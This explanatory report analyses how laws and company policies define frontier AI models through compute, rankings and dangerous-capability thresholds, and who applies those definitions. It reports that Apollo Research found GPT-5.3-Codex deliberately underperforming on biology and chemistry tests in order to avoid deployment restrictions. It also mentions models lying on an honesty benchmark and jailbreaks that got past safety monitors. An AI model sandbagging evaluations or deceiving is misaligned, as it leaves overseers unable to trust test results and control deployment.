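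Growth appears to have been slower than the forecasters assumed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch's median scenario has the number rising 18% a year. The report also estimated that the computing power behind these models has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, below Kumar and Manning's 4.1. Even so, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to exceed the EU threshold within months.

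France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its training-compute threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

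### A line tied to the largest model

The other option is to let the threshold rise automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that identifies the model trained with the most compute every three months. Until the next review, its rules cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much. They forecast that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator could plan its staffing. If the cutoff is raised to about a third of the largest model's compute, the median forecast falls to between six and eight.

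A relative threshold keeps the workload steady, but like other relative tests, it can cover one model and exempt an identical one released later. The largest estimate on Epoch's list is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. The threshold is one tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25, so the example model, at 1.06 × 10^26, is covered. If a rival then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and another company could release a copy of the example model without any duties. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

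A threshold that moves with the training compute of the largest model also requires the regulator to know that model's compute. A company can check its status under a fixed threshold from its own records, but under a moving one it can't do so unless the largest model's owner discloses a figure it may prefer to keep secret.

### How objective the number is

*Legal Considerations* describes training compute as easy to measure, monitor and verify. That is mostly right for a developer with its own logs, although *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) points to the lack of standardised ways to measure it. Measuring and verifying it is much harder for outsiders. Stanford HAI found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that their developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two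 inputs to the formula. In the EU, a company above the threshold must give the Commission its estimate and explain its method. California requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, but the report need not include training compute.

Epoch AI's list of 33 estimates shows how little outsiders can establish about training compute. Epoch rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It rates ten as speculative and gives no figure for eight of those ten. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

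When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch often estimates it from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose training compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, because the compute they use on each answer distorts the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores.

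The list also includes GPT-4.1 as a speculative entry. Epoch inferred that it had passed 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then. If Epoch is right, the model that OpenAI called "not a frontier model" falls under the EU's presumption, although models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The inference is a little circular, because lawmakers adopted compute to avoid arguments over benchmarks, but outsiders have to use benchmarks to estimate the compute.

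Better disclosure would fix much of this, but compute would still become a less reliable proxy for capability as training methods improve. *Legal Considerations* points out that capability is in turn a proxy for risk. Suppose that developers learn each year to reach a given capability with half the compute. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, and California's law would no longer cover it. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of unremarkable large models while missing efficient ones that are as capable as those it was written for.

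California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered not only models above a compute threshold but also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This would have covered newer models that reached the same performance with less compute, but it would have made the definition depend on benchmarks again. Amendments removed that provision and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded large models once they became cheap enough to train. SB 53 includes neither the performance test nor the cost minimum.

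### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common initial metric for picking out models that need further scrutiny, and Kumar and Manning, citing earlier work by Heim and Koessler, treat it as a first filter. Such a filter has to exempt thousands of small models with little effort and leave a manageable number for proper testing, which it can do even if it is wrong about some models.

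This is a good defence of the EU's approach, because a company whose large model turns out to be mediocre can present evidence to have it removed from the category, and the Commission can add a capable model that was trained with little compute. It defends California's approach less well, because California relies on the compute threshold alone. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt however capable it is. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to legislate further.

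A compute threshold also has to be low enough that dangerous models rarely fall below it, but a low threshold soon covers a great many models. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either expand their capacity and impose lighter duties on less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. The first option keeps the threshold low while limiting the burden on companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

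SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can determine a model's status early, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on training compute does well on early determination and fairly well on simplicity, but it will do badly on outside verification as long as developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

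## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Training compute and benchmark rankings are proxies for whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a country's computer networks. A capability threshold is based on that ability itself. A model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon is over the threshold, however little compute went into it and however strong its rivals are. Developers can't read this ability from a training log, so they have to infer it from tests, and their own staff decide what the results mean.

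### From a threat scenario to a verdict

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High, the lower of its two danger levels, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out most of the reasoning behind that decision.

The process starts with a threat scenario. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses that attackers could use, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. Staff also chose which harms to consider, focusing on sustained campaigns and setting aside phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse. A model that only made everyday cybercrime cheaper would therefore probably not count as High.

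The company then needs a written threshold. OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Experts could agree on everything a model had done and still disagree about whether its targets were reasonably hardened.

OpenAI can't test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack real companies, so it uses proxy tests, one for each skill. In professional "capture the flag" puzzles, the model must break into a vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden text. CVE-Bench tests the model on real weaknesses in web applications, and the Cyber Range tests it on simulated networks. OpenAI acknowledges that the puzzles test isolated skills, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

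Test results depend heavily on the test settings. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, chance of passing. With a single attempt, the same model would usually fail. The rule is defensible because attackers can also try again. The choice of scenarios also affects the score. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8. OpenAI had just added four of those scenarios, and the predecessor failed all four. Without them, the new model would have scored 91%.

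OpenAI compares the results with cut-off scores, which its later Frontier Governance Framework describes as performance levels, set in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI gave an indicative cut-off of 36.4% for one biology test, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It reports that GPT-5.3-Codex passed the three cyber tests, but the text of the system card does not give their cut-offs.

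Those missing numbers could matter because OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High by not being consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI may have given more weight to the Cyber Range, where the gap was much larger, but readers can't tell whether it did.

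Company staff then make a judgement. OpenAI treats success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High category, so its Safety Advisory Group and leadership also weigh other evidence. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems for security risks, found that the model solved none of the challenges in its suite of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

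The last decision is whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically and required identity checks for people who often used its riskier abilities. Testers spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks that got past the monitor on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected to detect and ban people who bypassed the safeguards.

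### How four companies word their thresholds

The table below compares OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The xAI entries follow METR's December 2025 summary.

| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Role of test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High level) | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Preset cut-offs, then an overall judgement |
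| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | No separate threshold | No fixed tests; the company argues its case in a report |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Adjustable alert thresholds, then further analysis |
| xAI | Covered as malicious use | Covered as malicious use | Strong emphasis on numerical limits |

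Because of these differences, OpenAI could rate a model High for its hacking ability while an equally capable model crossed no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy. Google's wording requires an estimate of expected harm, which depends on the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences as well as on the model.

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising every time a rival releases a better model. But a company may still consider rivals' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may take into account that another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic can make a similar argument, but if the argument plays a major role, its board and an oversight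 trust must approve the risk report.

Google's alert thresholds are meant to give early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. If a model reaches one but Google concludes that it is still far from the dangerous level, Google may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but Google also decides whether it was. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the changes but criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

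Anthropic admits that one of its thresholds "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company defines partly as doubling the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled rate would bring two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic introduced a version of this test in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

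### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex raised the question of whether OpenAI also needed safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills could do serious damage inside the company that made it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the allegation had legal weight because SB 53, which took effect in January, requires major developers to follow their published frameworks.

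OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that a High cyber rating alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

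Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the text before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since the company's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

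OpenAI's position is weak even if its reading of the framework is right, because it treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, but there it relied on the absence of evidence. Yet some evidence in the system card pointed towards such autonomy. OpenAI took the Cyber Range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. Neither observation proves a dangerous level of autonomy, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could rule one out by the standard it applied to hacking.

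In OpenAI's favour, it published the note itself on the day of the release, and had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months. But it conceded that this monitoring happened after the fact and would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, presented the Midas Project's side and pointed out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was monitoring every internal session in full and required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. In May 2026, the company designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document required by California's SB 53, so a future breach of the Preparedness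 Framework might not violate that law.

### xAI's limit on lying

Even when a framework sets a numerical limit, a developer can argue that it does not apply to a particular model. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. According to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

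Because the limit was a number, outsiders could see that 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50 without access to xAI's internal deliberations, so the argument moved to which models the limit covered. xAI's defence is somewhat plausible, since a test built around ordinary conversation may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it writes software. But the limit was meant to guard against loss of control, and Gallagher says this risk is arguably greater when a model acts on a user's behalf. A coding model could also do real harm by falsely reporting that its work had passed every test. If xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it should have written the exemption into the framework before it had a model that needed one.

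xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but her comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. The model was within the rule, though a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time. A fixed limit also gives a developer a reason to train for the benchmark until the score falls just below it.

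### Pressure to find that a model is safe

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore stop the company's work while its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, says, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

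Karnofsky's description of the pressure is credible because it doesn't flatter Anthropic. His assurance about the outcome is harder to assess, since outsiders have no record of the close calls. Anthropic has not always given in to the pressure. It adopted stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and still maintains them. But such pressure can influence a decision without anyone being dishonest, since staff who have to interpret an unclear result can keep testing until they get a welcome answer.

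It was also becoming harder to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone. In 2024, it had disclosed that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, though it considered the resulting risk low. Still, weak testing tends to make a model look less capable than it is, and the pressure favours errors in that direction.

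Anthropic rewrote the policy later that February. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own whenever it misses a safety standard. Staff should find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but the admission now has fewer consequences, which is why Gallagher treats the rewrite as the abandonment of a core commitment.

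Some of the old incentive may remain. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company's own conclusion therefore determines whether outsiders must examine its reasoning, unless the oversight trust requests a review for other reasons.

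### Outside tests of Astra

OpenAI's next major cyber rating did receive an outside check. A model reaches Critical, the company's highest level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a forthcoming model. It then concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, according to a statement that OODA Loop quoted.

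Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of the verdict. The company also strengthened the model's defences. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The outside evidence comes from Irregular, which had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model showed stronger hacking ability than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three of its test suites. One suite has 22 well-defined single tasks in network attacks, vulnerability research and avoiding detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

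OpenAI's definition of Critical includes the ability to plan and carry out a whole attack. Narrow tasks like these do not show that a model can do this, but Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks comes closer to testing it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on the suite in February, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 27% success rate and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%.

The third suite, FrontierCyber, bears on the other part of the definition, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, because Irregular uses real software and hardware for it. Here are the success rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

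| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved greatly but did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. It failed every elite challenge, which leaves some room to argue about whether it meets the criterion of "many hardened real-world critical systems".

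Outside testers need to check the models a developer calls safe as well as those it calls dangerous, because a developer under commercial pressure is more likely to err by calling a dangerous model safe. Irregular's comparison offers limited reassurance. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical, and that model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in all three suites, so the company's distinction between the two matched a difference that an outsider could observe. This can't establish that the lower rating was right, since GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded on 17% of the hard FrontierCyber challenges.

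### Close to the risk but hard to check

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they track the harm the commitments are meant to prevent. With separate thresholds for biology and hacking, the developer also knows what kind of protection to build.

Capability thresholds are also the definitions most open to interpretation by the company being judged. Disputes over a compute threshold concern what to include in one total, whereas a capability threshold leaves room to argue about the scenario, wording, tests, cut-offs, evidence and adequacy of safeguards. The developer usually settles all six, and it can also decide that an evaluation of an older version covers an update. Government thresholds do not necessarily make outside verification possible, since the level that triggers duties under Executive Order 14409 is classified.

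Even an honest developer can get misleading test results from a model. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deception, reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI sensibly treats a one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities, but that makes a low score weak evidence that the model is below a threshold.

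OpenAI treats a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out. This is a good response to this uncertainty if the company applies it consistently, but it also requires the company to run the tests. A developer has to test a model to know whether it crosses a capability threshold, so these thresholds are better suited to choosing a model's safeguards than to deciding which models to test.

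## Who writes, applies and checks the definition

Whether a definition relies on rankings, compute or dangerous abilities, someone has to decide whether a particular model meets it, and ideally someone else can correct mistakes. Voluntary commitments give nobody else that power. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments decides for itself whether its model matches "the most advanced models". Critics can object in public, as they did over GPT-4.1, and hope the company responds.

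Laws give other people a say, but most of them still leave the first decision to the developer.

### California: developers classify themselves

California's legislature wrote the definition in SB 53, developers apply it to themselves, and the Attorney General can sue. No agency has to confirm that a model is frontier, and a company that concludes its model is below the compute threshold doesn't have to tell anyone. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law.

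A lawsuit over whether a model counts as frontier would be hard to win. The Attorney General would have to show that the model had passed the compute threshold, and the best evidence would be in the developer's own logs. An insider could help, but SB 53 protects employees who report violations of its disclosure rules only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster may know the compute total best but might not be protected.

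Sometimes even the developer can't tell whether its model is frontier. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, considers a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. SB 53 appears to count the compute used to train the original model toward the new model's total, but the original developer may never have disclosed that figure. In that case, neither the company nor the state would know whether the new model meets the definition.

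### From a regulator's rule to a yearly recommendation

California considered letting a regulator update the definition. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could adopt regulations changing which models the law covered. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the legislature removed that power in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

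The state's Department of Technology, which oversees government IT projects, now reviews the definitions instead. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, it must recommend any changes it thinks the law's three main definitions need. They set out which models are frontier, which companies count as frontier developers, and which of those companies count as large. *From veto to victory*, by the law firm BCLP, presents the review as a way to keep the law current and quotes a state-commissioned report's recommendation that thresholds be "flexible and readily updated". The review achieves this only weakly, because the department makes recommendations once a year and only the legislature can adopt them.

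There was a reasonable case for removing the Attorney General's power. An official who both defines the covered companies and sues them has a lot of control over the outcome, and companies can plan more easily around a definition that only a new law can change. But updating the definition by law takes longer. If the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, a new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above California's threshold roughly doubles over 2027.

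California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to aim for definitions that companies can apply early and simply, and that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The department must also consider international standards and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments. If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, California's definitions should match the federal ones as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

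The statute does not rank these aims, which can conflict. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute. That settles the company's status very early, but outsiders can't observe an intention, and they can rarely test a model before its release. The department will have to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for a definition that outsiders can check.

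It has not shown how it will do so. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited public comment on all three terms until 1 June 2026, contains no draft. As of August, the state's register entry for the review, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filed report.

### New York adds an office and a public list

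New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day California's first recommendations are due. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced its definitions with California's. Both laws use the same compute threshold and the same revenue threshold of $500 million a year for a "large" frontier developer.

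Developers will again classify themselves, but New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

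The list will name companies, not models, and it won't include a company that decides it is not a frontier developer. But people will be able to see who is missing, and journalists and the state's Attorney General can ask why a well-known developer with billions in revenue isn't listed. In California, a company could make the same decision without anyone noticing.

The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The Attorney General can seek larger penalties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives the maximums as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and lists missing disclosure statements among the violations.

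The office also has the rulemaking power that California withheld from its Attorney General. It can adopt regulations to implement the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It probably can't change the compute threshold, because the legislature wrote the number into the act. But it could arguably specify which computing operations count and require developers to report their totals. Those reports would give New York the evidence that California's Attorney General lacks. From 2028, the office must report to the governor and legislature every year, including any changes to the law it recommends.

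### The European Commission can overrule a developer

Under the EU's AI Act, a company also applies the definition first, but it must notify the European Commission if its model passes the compute threshold. The Commission can reject the company's case for an exemption. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, but the Commission does not have to agree. This is the only regime compared here that gives independent experts a formal role in classifying models.

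A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again. Over six months, the length of task that leading models can complete more than triples, by METR's latest estimate. Because the EU's underlying test compares a model with the most advanced ones, a company might argue that its rivals' progress is a new reason.

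The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list is more useful than New York's list of companies, because a customer or researcher can look up a particular model. The Act sets no deadline for the first edition. The Commission's enforcement powers are new. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that its AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

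### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order tells several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, in consultation with other officials.

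The phrase could refer to the threshold, individual models or both. Mingyan Liu reads it as both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the director would both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Developers could ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they would help the government choose. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court and sets out no appeal. A company that disagrees can decline to take part,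 but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that refusals by major developers could leave gaps in coverage.

The administration finished the framework around its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. On 3 August, an official told CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Groups from the left and right called for publication, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations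 Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

It makes sense to keep the tests, and perhaps the threshold, secret. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the agency most. These risks do not explain why the procedure must be secret, and the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified.

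Because of the secrecy, outsiders also have to guess at the definition. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's other article on the subject for the Center for American Progress, describes covered frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, much like the Seoul wording. But the order bases the category on cyber ability. A model could be among the best overall and fall below a cyber threshold, or the reverse, and nobody outside the process can tell how often a model would meet only one of the two definitions.

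### Two interventions before the threshold was due

In June, the government restricted models from two companies, weeks before the agencies had to finish the threshold. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's employees. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

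In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and that it understood the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known software flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

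If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, the government treated similar abilities differently. Outsiders can't check this because the government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to bring them back. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), its letter cited promises by Anthropic to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with the government on releasing both current and future models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

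Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American AI company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at about 20 partners and reported that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the arrangement more mildly, saying only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

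### Is it a licensing system?

Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticised the government for not hiring the necessary experts and called the approvals "almost vibes-based", in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted from Politico.

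The administration's formal position is that participation is voluntary, and the order includes an express statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that the White House still opposed AI regulation in general, and described its case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy". According to a commentary in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a permit system through this order, because he would have needed a basis in an existing law or a new one from Congress.

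The administration is right about the text of the order, but the critics describe more accurately how companies experienced it. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, so it did not need the order to take a model off the market. When the White House approached OpenAI less than two weeks later, the company had good reason to treat the request as compulsory, even if nobody threatened it. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and a government that learns of a serious danger needs to act quickly. The delay was also short, as GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days.

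The harder problem is that officials chose the models one at a time. Neither company had a definition to check its model against beforehand, and nobody can now check whether the government would treat an equally capable model the same way.

### Choosing which document is binding

A developer can also influence what its frontier status requires by choosing which of its policies to place under the law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each company writes its own. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic wrote that the older policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

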